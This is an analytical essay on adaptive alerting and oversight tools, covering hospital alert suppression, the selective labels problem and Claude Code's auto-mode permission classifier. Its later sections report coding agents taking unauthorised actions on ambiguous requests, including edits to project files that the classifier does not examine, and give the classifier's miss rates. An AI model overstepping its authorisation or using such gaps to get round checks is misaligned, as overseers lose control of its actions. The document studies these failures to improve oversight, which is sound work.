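Asking people what they want to see removes some of the guesswork. Freitas and colleagues built such a feature for Defender, though it isn't switched on. An incident's score is the sum of points for its parts, such as the detector that raised the alarm or the involvement of an important account. Analysts could click to see more or less of each part, and each click would raise or lower that part's weight by about 12%. Six clicks in the same direction would bring the weight to its limit of double or half its original value.

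The limits are a useful safeguard. Suppose an incident scores 60 points, 40 of them for an unusual login. The login would still add 20 points however often analysts asked to see fewer unusual logins, so the incident would still score 40. It might fall out of the top ten, but it would remain in the queue. However, the preferences would apply to a whole organisation, so an analyst who dislikes a warning could push it down for colleagues who take it seriously.

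Stated preferences are best for things people know about themselves, like how much detail they want. They are a poor way to find a blind spot, because Ruth can't report a weakness she doesn't know she has.

#### Measured errors

Ruth and the person who knows the packages are safe would give different answers when a package is malicious. A tool can use this difference only if the right answer is already known, for example from seeded test cases. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. They had 147 people solve logic puzzles with AI advice, which they deliberately made wrong in some puzzles.

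Two such puzzles, which took about six minutes to reach on average, were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half of the group that followed wrong advice more often, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding response times, personality traits and how often people agreed with the AI did not improve the prediction. This suggests that, at least for this kind of puzzle, a couple of well-chosen tests can be more useful than a long record of ordinary behaviour.

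Other tools for AI-assisted decisions also measure performance. Harvard's engineering school describes a system that chooses how to help people based partly on a test of their initial skill. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) adapts help to how much a person trusts the AI. Its evaluation counts cases of over-reliance and under-reliance, which requires knowing the right answers.

But general over-reliance is different from a blind spot. To find Ruth's blind spot, the tool would have to include several packages among its tests, since anyone can miss one. Tests also take time away from real work and cover only the kinds of problem that someone thought to include.

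### Few tests with real supervisors

The table covers the monitoring and permission tools described here that change what a person sees or has to answer. Most of them have not adapted to real people at work.

| Tool | What it responds to | Whom it adapts to | How researchers tested the adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone highlights (Klößner and colleagues) | Simulated gaze | A typical person, so far | In simulation |
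| Permission predictions (Wu and colleagues) | Past answers | Each user | On recorded answers to imaginary requests |
| Web agent (Huq and colleagues) | Past interventions | Groups of similar users | With 16 people, who rated it |
| Convoy cues (Jei and colleagues) | Current gaze, by a fixed rule | Whoever is watching | With 25 people in a simulator |
| Defender preferences (Freitas and colleagues) | Stated preferences | Each organisation | As a background feature, not with customers |

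Two of the five have adapted to live users, but neither learned one individual's habits. None has adapted to professional supervisors in their normal jobs. Defender comes closest to real use, since tens of thousands of organisations have its ranking, but they all get the version without learned preferences. Similar work on security alerts has the same gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes L2DHF, a 2025 system that learns from analysts' feedback which alerts to put first, but its tests used simulated feedback.

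The test of the web agent also did not show whether predicting interventions improved oversight, because the researchers did not report whether users caught more or fewer of the agent's mistakes. Users instead rated matters such as effort, control and speed, and average ratings were 36.8% higher than for an earlier version that didn't predict interventions. Twelve of the 16 people had never used the earlier version, so most of the comparison was between different people.

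Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive, so in the last weeks the researchers gave them a filter for choosing which conversations to review. The filter made the work more stimulating and let the tutors focus their effort. The tutors set it themselves, so it was adaptable rather than adaptive. A tool that learned from their choices would learn partly which conversations they found interesting, and the assistant's worst mistakes might be in conversations they found dull.

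## When would it learn to work around a blind spot?

Few tests have involved real supervisors, so most of the answer has to come from theory. Whether the tool learns to work around a blind spot depends largely on what designers reward it for and what kinds of help it can give.

### When is an alert worth showing?

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel worked out when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. In their model, the value of an alert is the loss it prevents by getting the person to read the message sooner. If waiting costs $2 a minute and the person will check their inbox in five minutes anyway, an alert can save at most $10. The computer should show it only if the interruption costs less than that.

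The value of an alert therefore depends on what the person would have noticed without it. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* applies similar reasoning to people who supervise teams of agents. Even information that isn't new can deserve an alert if the person is acting as though they don't know it.

The email formula assumes that people read a message once the computer alerts them to it, but a supervisor may ignore a warning. The version below allows for that. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. For one supervisor and one kind of problem:

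- u is the chance that the supervisor catches the problem unaided
- a is the chance that they catch it with an alert
- V is the expected loss that a catch avoids
- H is the cost of the alert, mostly in the supervisor's time and attention

The alert is worth showing if V × (a − u) is greater than H.

Suppose a tool flags suspicious packages that an agent tries to install. One flagged package in 50 is malicious and would do $5,000 of damage, and anyone who checks a malicious package will recognise it. Checking a flagged package avoids an expected loss of $100, so V = 100. An ordinary alert costs $15 of the supervisor's time, so H = 15.

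An alert raises the share of these packages that Anna checks from 80% to 90%, and the share that Ben checks from 10% to 20%. For either of them, a 10-point increase in the chance of a check is worth $10. The alert costs more than that, so it isn't worth showing to either of them.

Now suppose the designers add a stronger alert that makes the supervisor look up who published the package before approving it. The alert costs $30 and raises Ben's chance of checking to 70%, which reduces the expected damage by $60. For Anna, the reduction would be only $20 even if the alert made her check every package. The table shows the expected damage from missed packages plus the cost of the alert.

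| Supervisor | No alert | Ordinary alert | Stronger alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $20 | $25 | At least $30 |
| Ben | $90 | $95 | $60 |

A tool that minimises this total will correct Ben's blind spot if it has the stronger alert. If it has only the ordinary alert, it will show him nothing, even though he misses nine in ten malicious packages. It would then accommodate his blind spot despite having a sensible objective, because the ordinary alert doesn't help him enough.

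A tool that shows only the alerts people are likely to respond to fails in a different way. If the cutoff is a 50% response rate, it will show the ordinary alert to Anna, who hardly needs it, and show Ben nothing. Its record will still look excellent, because supervisors respond to 90% of the alerts it shows. With the stronger alert, even this tool would help Ben, though it would also keep bothering Anna.

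Sending every alert to whoever is weakest would be just as wrong. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment with over 53,000 college students that tested messages encouraging them to renew their financial aid. In one year, messaging everyone raised the share who filed early by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. Targeting the students who seemed least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The researchers estimate that messaging a well-chosen half would achieve about 75% of the benefit of messaging everyone. Perhaps the students least likely to renew needed more than a message, as Ben needs more than an ordinary alert.

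In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated an assistant that could offer more than one kind of help. The simulated people had to look at an object, remember it and walk to the matching end of a maze. The assistant could do nothing, remind them what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories mostly alone and to remind moderately forgetful people. It gave the most forgetful more direct instructions, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once. An assistant that could only give reminders would have had little reason to help them.

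### Why designers reward responses

Counting responses to an alert is easier than measuring the alert's benefit, which depends on what would have happened without it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. They wanted Copilot to show a suggestion only if it would save the programmer time. But their best estimate of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation in that time, so they instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

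In records from 535 programmers, their filter could have hidden about 53% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of those. Out of every 100 suggestions, it would have hidden about five that programmers had accepted. The acceptance rate would still have risen from 22.5% to about 38% (the paper gives 45.6%, apparently because of an error in its formula). A company that looked only at the acceptance rate would not notice the loss of those five accepted suggestions.

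That may be a good tradeoff for code suggestions, because a programmer who doesn't see one can still write the code. It is riskier for warnings, because the people who ignore a warning may be the ones who most need it. Mozannar and colleagues point out that someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next, so the system can avoid generating it. If the same rule were applied to warnings, the tool would stop warning Ben.

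They also warn that acceptance may stop being a good measure once it becomes the target. For each correct solution in one test, a model picked the opening fragment that programmers seemed most likely to accept. When it could already see part of the solution, it picked only the first token, a word or piece of a word, for at least 40 of 164 problems. People are more likely to accept a short fragment because it contains less to disagree with. A warning system rewarded for acceptance might come to favour small, obvious problems over serious ones that take effort to understand.

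Responses can be a good guide when nobody would catch a problem unaided. In that case u is close to zero for everyone, so the people most likely to respond are also the people who benefit most. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about online platforms. Maximising engagement can fail to give users what they value when their preferences conflict, but the size of the problem depends on the content, and surveys can help.

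Even a tool rewarded for what the supervisor knows, like the drone highlighting system, may withhold highlights that the person is likely to ignore.

### What does a dismissal mean?

Suppose Ruth and Dan each receive 100 package warnings, two of them about malicious packages. Dan recognises the 98 harmless packages at a glance, dismisses those warnings and blocks the two malicious packages. Ruth blocks two harmless packages because their names look odd, and dismisses the other 98 warnings, including the two about malicious packages.

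Dan and Ruth have each dismissed 98% of their warnings, so a tool that always predicts a dismissal will be right 98% of the time for both. If it learns only from dismissals, it will treat them alike, even though Dan caught every problem and Ruth caught none.

Hiding the warnings from Ruth would do no immediate damage, because she was already ignoring the ones that mattered. The harm is that the tool responds to her dismissals by hiding warnings it perhaps should have explained better. When fewer warnings appear, she and her manager may think there is less to worry about.

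Dismissals also depend on what the person is doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues used data from 21 programmers who had labelled what they were doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking code. Adding those labels to the model raised its accuracy in predicting acceptances from 62% to 84%. In the larger set of records, adding the programmer's identity to the model improved its predictions only slightly. Much of what looks like a personal habit may therefore depend on what the person is doing at that moment.

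### Can more data reveal what a supervisor wants?

Collecting more of Ruth's clicks would not settle whether she has a blind spot. The reason is a general result that Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a set of wants and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly the same actions.

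So even a tool that could predict everything Ruth will ever do could not choose between these explanations from her behaviour alone:

- Ruth wants to keep malicious packages out but can't recognise them.
- Ruth doesn't care about packages and approves them to save time.
- Ruth wants malicious packages installed and is good at getting her way.

The last explanation is absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that it can't be ruled out by Occam's razor, the usual principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. "Ruth wants to do exactly what she does" is about as short as any explanation can be, because the program only has to describe her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to describe what she gets wrong, so it is probably longer, though they argue for this step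 without proving it.

We can't even determine whether Ruth wants safe or unsafe packages by choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior. Someone who wants safe packages and makes a few mistakes behaves exactly like someone who wants unsafe ones and nearly always fails to get them. Turning one explanation into the other takes only a few extra symbols, so the two are almost equally simple.

A tool that treats Ruth's approvals as her preferences in effect uses the simplest explanation of them, which is that she never makes mistakes. Under that explanation she can't have a blind spot, and the obvious way to serve her is accommodation.

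Solving this problem requires assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable, which Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. People often make them when they judge one another. The result is less discouraging for oversight than for inferring human values in general, because the supervisor's job supplies the most important assumption. Ruth's employer wants her to keep malicious packages out, so approving one is a mistake, whatever she prefers. The tool still has to find out which packages are malicious, which it can't learn from her clicks.

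A tool can infer more from behaviour when it starts with more detailed assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that people may have false beliefs and may overvalue immediate rewards, then infers their preferences and these shortcomings together. Even so, several explanations often fit the same few actions.

Zhu and colleagues assumed more, since their program was given the simulated person's goal and the way their memory failed, and had to infer only how quickly they forgot. Its error fell by 90% within 45 steps, but the simulated people forgot exactly as the program modeled. If Ruth has never learned what a malicious package looks like, a program that models only forgetting will infer that she is forgetful and remind her of things she never knew.

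### Suppressed alerts leave no evidence

A tool can learn that an alert is useless by continuing to show it, but once it suppresses an alert, it can't learn in the same way that this was a mistake, because the supervisor has nothing to respond to. Suppose the tool stopped showing Ben ordinary alerts in March, when it estimated his response rate at 20%. He has since taken a course on package security and would now respond to 70% of them, but the tool's estimate is still 20%.

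Bad luck alone can lead a tool to work around a weakness the supervisor doesn't have. Suppose a supervisor responds to 60% of alerts, and the tool permanently stops showing them if the supervisor responds to four or fewer out of ten. The chance of that happening in any one set of ten is about 17%. If the tool repeats the test on every new set, the chance that the supervisor still gets alerts after twelve sets is about 11%.

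Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. An algorithm trained on the court's records therefore learns only from the people earlier judges chose to release.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulated a bank that at first lent only to people above a certain credit score, then learned from their repayments. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the rule it learned was almost useless, even though the simulation drew 10,000 scores. The paper also proved that some learning methods can never recover from a starting rule that is too strict if they always use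 a fixed cutoff. These methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the data they have, and the bank had no repayment data on the people it had wrongly rejected.

Retraining can even make a model's error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a lender with two kinds of applicants, all of whom would repay. The lender accepts only one kind, which makes up 10% of applicants. After retraining on those people alone, its model gives the other 90% the lowest chance of repaying that its settings allow. If it had been retrained on everyone's results, it would have accepted them all. The model is artificially crude, since it can rate one kind higher only by rating the other lower, but a tool that learns from Anna's responses and gets none from Ben could make a similar mistake.

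### What it costs to find out

The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes acting against the current prediction to see what happens. Theorists study a version of the problem called apple tasting, in which a person sorts good apples from bad ones but learns the truth only about those they bite. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) is a recent mathematical treatment. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) proposes tasting a random selection of the apples the learner would have left alone. Its algorithm counts errors separately for each type of action, because some types are far more common than others. An oversight tool would need to do the same, or it might run nearly all its tests on routine deletions and hardly any on packages.

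A little exploration can be enough. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the bank can learn the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan, for example by accepting every hundredth person. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) describes a related test with AI agents. A program decides whether calling a particular skill is worthwhile, and gets the result only if it makes the call. Randomly making some of the calls it would have skipped improved its predictions on average, but the results varied a lot, and the test didn't count the cost of the extra calls.

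For oversight, exploration could mean showing a random share of the suppressed alerts. Suppose Ben's tool shows him ten extra ordinary alerts a month. Each one costs $15 and prevents an expected loss of $10, so the ten have a net cost of $50. If the tool tries the stronger alert instead, each one costs $30 and prevents an expected loss of $60, so the ten have a net gain of $300, and the tool learns that Ben will respond to them. The true cost could be higher if the extra interruptions make him pay less attention to his other alerts.

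Banks and courts take a risk when they explore, because they have to lend to people who may not repay or release people who may not return. An oversight tool takes less risk when it shows an extra warning, since that mainly takes time. Withholding warnings is more dangerous. A tool that always alerts Anna can't learn how much she would catch unaided unless it withholds warnings that might be real. Seeded test cases are safer, because a missed one does no damage.

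Valdrighi and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't require exploration. When some people's results are missing, their method uses a range of possible results instead of a single guess and plans for the worst case in that range. In lending simulations, this worked almost as well as having everyone's results. A cautious oversight tool could similarly treat Ben's response rate as unknown after a few months of silence. This would prevent unjustified confidence, but the tool still couldn't use a wide range to predict what Ben would do.

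Independent evidence of Ben's mistakes can also break the loop. A lender can't observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, but a later security scan or another reviewer might identify a malicious package that Ben approved, whether or not the tool warned him. The tool could then count the approval as a miss and learn how often Ben misses such packages unaided, though it would still have to show him some alerts to learn whether they help.

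This evidence may arrive months late, and some will never arrive. If a package copies customer records and nobody notices, the tool will keep treating Ben's approval as correct.

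## What happened when deployed tools learned from their users?

Ben's tool is invented, but clinicians in New York worked with a similar one for six weeks in early 2019. It withheld a vaccination reminder whenever the clinician seemed unlikely to act on it. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first machine-learning system to suppress alerts in practice. It is the closest real case to an oversight tool that learns from what each person neglects.

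### The shingles alert pilot

At NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system, the number of pop-up alerts for clinicians grew from 13 in 2012 to 107 in 2018. Clinicians also saw a reminder at the side of the screen when a patient was due for a shingles vaccine. They could open an order for the vaccine, override the reminder, postpone it or record that the patient had declined. Over about two years, 780 clinicians received 695,311 of these reminders. They responded in some way to only 16% of them and ordered the vaccine 5% of the time.

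Individual clinicians differed widely from those averages. Some never responded to the reminder, while others responded up to 92% of the time. The researchers therefore gave their model each clinician's recent and long-term response rates, role and specialty, along with some facts about the patient. The clinician's response history had the most influence on the model's decisions.

The system ran through the same steps every day:

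1. It retrained the model with the previous day's data.
2. The model scored the next day's scheduled appointments by how likely the clinician was to respond to the reminder or order the vaccine.
3. The system set a cutoff that about half of the alerts would fall below.
4. It suppressed the alerts below the cutoff, except at a patient's first primary care visit. Walk-in patients also kept their alerts, because the system worked only from the appointment list.

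The researchers and clinical staff chose to suppress half the alerts after a simulation on past visits. The model would have hidden 6,490 alerts, and clinicians had ignored all but 15 of them. The researchers estimated that vaccine orders would fall by about 1%.

The pilot ran for six weeks, with the model on one week and off the next. The table shows the weekly averages.

| Weekly average | Model off | Model on | Change |
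|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,123.7 | 3,541.0 | −42.2% |
| Alerts that got a response | 1,162.3 | 1,118.3 | −3.8% |
| Vaccine orders | 331.3 | 326.3 | −1.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 1,166.3 responses with the model off, but the table gives a different figure, which fits the paper's other calculations. Chen and colleagues concluded that a hospital can suppress alerts this way "without detriment to overall order rates".

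### What six weeks can show

The drop of five orders a week was not statistically significant, but the pilot had only three weeks of data on each side and could have missed a large effect. The averages and their week-to-week variation imply a 95% confidence interval from about 60 fewer orders a week to about 50 more, so the true loss could have been nearly a fifth of all orders. The pilot also had almost no chance of detecting the 1% loss that the researchers had predicted, or about three orders a week.

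Responses to alerts fell by 44 a week, which could also be chance. At the simulation's rate of 15 lost responses per 6,490 hidden alerts, hiding about 2,600 alerts a week should have reduced responses by only about six. A longer trial could have shown whether the model was hiding useful alerts more often than the simulation suggested.

The researchers hoped that showing clinicians fewer alerts would make them pay more attention to the rest. They report that the "signal-to-noise ratio", the number of orders divided by the number of alerts that led to no order, rose by 78%. However, this ratio rises whenever alerts decrease and orders stay about the same. If clinicians had become more attentive, the total number of responses should have gone up, but it went down slightly. This was a weak test of the idea, though, because the pilot reduced only one of the many alerts that clinicians saw.

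Switching every week was a sensible way to keep seasonal changes from distorting the results, but it also gave clinicians all their usual reminders every other week. A doctor who asks patients about shingles because of last week's reminders might stop asking after several months without any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may adjust to seeing fewer alerts and order fewer vaccines as a result.

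The researchers couldn't measure how clinicians would have responded to the suppressed alerts (the selective labels problem again), so they relied on totals for the whole system. They also noted that the mix of clinicians who accepted alerts did not change, and took this as a sign that the mix of patients offered the vaccine had not changed either. This is weak evidence because clinicians who never responded to the reminder were not in that mix before the pilot, so it would have stayed the same even if the model had hidden all their alerts.

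If those clinicians were already ignoring the reminder, hiding it probably did their patients little harm during the pilot. But it removed the one existing prompt that might have changed the clinicians' behavior, and the researchers didn't replace it. In the terms used here, this was accommodation. It was a reasonable way to reduce interruptions, but it wasn't designed to get more patients vaccinated.

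### Is an ignored alert a useless alert?

Chen and colleagues' system suppressed alerts that its model predicted clinicians would not respond to, which they call "low-value". Clinicians often have good reasons not to respond. The patient may have come in with a broken wrist, or may have refused the recommended vaccine last month. But clinicians may also ignore alerts out of habit, and a model trained on their responses can't easily distinguish habit from good judgement.

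*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) studied a habit of this kind at a hospital campus in Singapore. An alert there warned doctors that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and might get an infection. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors saw 66,049 alerts and dismissed 91.2%. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is too fast to read the text. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first alert and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth.

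The researchers calculated each doctor's habit strength with a simple learning rule:

new habit strength = old habit strength + rate × (action − old habit strength)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 if they act on it. Suppose the rate is 0.1 and a doctor starts with a habit strength of 0. The first dismissal raises it to 0.1, the second to 0.19, and ten in a row to about 0.65. If the doctor acts on the eleventh alert, habit strength falls only to about 0.59. In the hospital's records, a rise of one standard deviation in a doctor's habit strength was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

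Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove habit caused the dismissals. A doctor might decide on Monday that a patient still needs the catheter, not record the reason, and correctly dismiss the same alert all week. The records would show a strong habit even though the doctor had thought about the decision. But doctors dismissed the alerts so quickly that they probably didn't consider each one separately. The researchers advise anyone who uses dismissal rates to judge an alert's relevance to check how quickly people dismissed it. The shingles model had less data on clinicians' responses, because they could ignore the reminder without clicking anything.

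People don't inevitably tune out an alert as it gets older. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that hospitals should first cut the repeats for everyone, which doesn't require a model of any individual clinician.

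Most dismissals are probably justified. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately. If that is right, a model trained to predict dismissals would learn mostly from good decisions, but roughly one in ten of the dismissals in its training data would be a mistake that was not labelled as one.

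### What followed the pilot

Chen and colleagues planned to extend their system to other alerts and test it in randomised trials, but no such trial seems to have appeared. Most similar models have not been used outside the laboratory.

Software at eight hospitals in the Partners HealthCare system warned clinicians when they ordered a laboratory test that duplicated another. In *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021) used records of 60,399 alerts to build a model that predicted which warnings clinicians would follow. They estimated that the model could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 additional duplicate tests.

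With both numbers, a hospital can decide whether hiding the warnings is worthwhile. Up to one unnecessary blood test for every ten or so interruptions avoided may be acceptable, but the same rate would be terrible if each hidden warning let in a malicious package. The estimate of 200 also leaves out some of the harm. It treats hiding a warning as harmless if the clinician would have ordered the duplicate test anyway, even when ignoring the warning would have been a mistake.

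Some of the patterns the model learned seem to reflect good clinical judgement. For instance, clinicians were less likely to cancel a duplicate test when the patient's earlier result had been abnormal, which is often a good reason to repeat it. But Baron and colleagues also found signs that compliance with the alert depended on who the clinician was. A hospital could safely adjust the alert for abnormal results for everyone, but adjusting it for the clinician would mean warning some clinicians less often than others about the same test.

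*Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) went further towards personal tailoring. Its model predicted how doctors at a Taiwanese hospital would respond to prescription warnings, using each doctor's identity as one input. The researchers tested the predictions only on past records. They suggested withholding the warnings that a doctor would probably reject, or showing them without interrupting, and emailing the doctor a weekly report of all the alerts. The report would at least let doctors see what the system had hidden, but a patient could take the wrong drug for several days before it arrived, and a doctor who dismisses pop-ups by habit may not read the email either.

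At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Siru Liu and colleagues instead used predicted dismissals to look for improvements to the alerts' rules, so any change would apply to every clinician. They trained a model to predict when users would dismiss an alert, then examined how it made its predictions (VUMC News, 2024). Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the method produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and clinicians indicated in interviews that another 20 fitted best practice. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

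The 96 useful suggestions were less than 6% of the total. Some of the others may have been good ideas that nobody had acted on yet, but the low share is a reason not to let a model suppress alerts just because it can predict that users will dismiss them. At Vanderbilt, people could reject a bad suggestion before it affected anyone, whereas the New York system applied its predictions automatically the next day.

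Most hospital alerts still don't adapt to individuals. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people in 2023 and 2024 at one hospital in Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners HealthCare. One clinician wanted a system that showed only the alerts they had personally found useful. The people who approve alerts worried more about missing something, and one described a strong leaning towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". The hospital system had thousands of alerts and retired at most two a month. Clinicians in that position would understandably welcome a tool that learned what they ignore.

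### When users write their own exceptions

Claude Code users can write rules that stop approval prompts from appearing. By June 2026, roughly half of active command-line users had such a rule for shell commands, and almost all of them had a very broad one. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

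A rule like this is weak evidence of which commands a user considers safe. Suppose Dan gets tired of approving the same test script, so he allows all Python programs. Later, the agent writes a Python program that deletes old customer records, and the rule allows it. Approvals would be no better for a tool to learn from, because users approve 97% of prompts.

Anthropic instead had an automated classifier review commands in auto mode. When a user switches to auto mode, the broad rules stop applying, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip this review. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad rules apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

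Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's instructions, most of which are the same for every user. These shared instructions cover how to work out what a command would really do and whether the user has authorised it. Users and organisations can customise which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. Dan's employer could therefore specify that a certain storage server belongs to the company. It would have to do so in writing, because a month of quick approvals wouldn't create a new exception.

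The change now affects most of the tool's users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

### How well does the shared check work?

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. Unlike the testers, the classifier did no worse late in a session.

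In this experiment, inattentive testers added almost nothing to the automatic classifier. They refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. If Anthropic had required approval from both, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This result has several limitations. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, so they may have been more or less careful than usual. And every planted command was clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

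Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

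In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The company calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Independent researchers have focused on this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel "my stale job" on a system full of similar jobs, some of which belonged to other people. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors. The table shows the results for Claude Code's permission check.

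| Test | Actions it should have stopped | Share missed | Share of acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier test | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier examined | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 unauthorised actions | 54% | 37% |

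Ji and colleagues found an overall miss rate of 81%, because the agent made some of the unauthorised changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't examine. They stress that their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, since they designed their requests to be hard and Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Even so, a check that misses more than half of the unauthorised actions and blocks about a third of the acceptable ones does little to help with ambiguous requests. Competitors' checks did worse on misses. The one in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, and the one in Qwen Code approved 28 of 35.

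Neither team asked people to judge the same actions, so these tests can't show whether a human supervisor would do better. Dan might immediately recognise that a job belongs to a colleague, but he might also approve its cancellation without looking if it were his sixtieth prompt of the day.

### Two responses to inattention

The hospital and Anthropic both started with prompts that people mostly ignored or approved automatically, and both ended up showing fewer of them. In New York, the model counted a clinician's neglect in favor of stopping the reminders, and no other check covered the cases that clinicians no longer saw. In Claude Code, by contrast, a classifier examines many of the commands that users had exempted from review.

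With a shared check, Ruth might see as few package prompts as she does now, but software would examine each installation regardless of what she had approved before. She wouldn't get better at recognising malicious packages. Neither organisation tested whether its users' judgement improved.

Replacing the person's check is also easier for some tasks than others. Software can block a command by itself, but someone has to talk to a patient about a vaccine. If a doctor keeps ignoring the reminder, a hospital could send it to a different person. One clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper asked for something similar, wondering why doctors rather than nurses had to respond to an alert about antiseptic wipes.

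A shared check still needs some information from the individual user. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. For example, one request was to delete old files, but it didn't specify that only the user's own files were meant. When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change and judged the same actions again, the share of unauthorised actions that Claude Code's check missed fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of acceptable actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so sentences written by real users would probably work less well.

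An interface could ask for that sentence at the start of a task, when the user is still paying attention. It would then adapt to what the user had decided to permit, which the 97% approval rate does not show.

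## Can tailored help correct a person's errors?

Tailored help can correct some errors, at least within a single session and when researchers know the right answers. The best evidence comes from AI-assisted decisions, in which software recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. This resembles supervising an agent, since Ruth also has to decide when to accept what a machine proposes. But participants in these experiments saw wrong answers often, and missing one did no harm.

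Many attempts to help people with such decisions fail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Giving people extra help made them better at this in seven studies and worse in five, and had no explicit effect in six.

### Explanations that depend on trust

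People tend to accept too much AI advice when they trust the AI a lot, and to reject too much when they don't. Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested a way to counteract both tendencies in *Adjust for Trust*. Laypeople answered science questions with two options each, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases, following the same steps each time:

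1. They chose an answer by themselves.
2. They saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their own answer.
3. They learned the correct answer.
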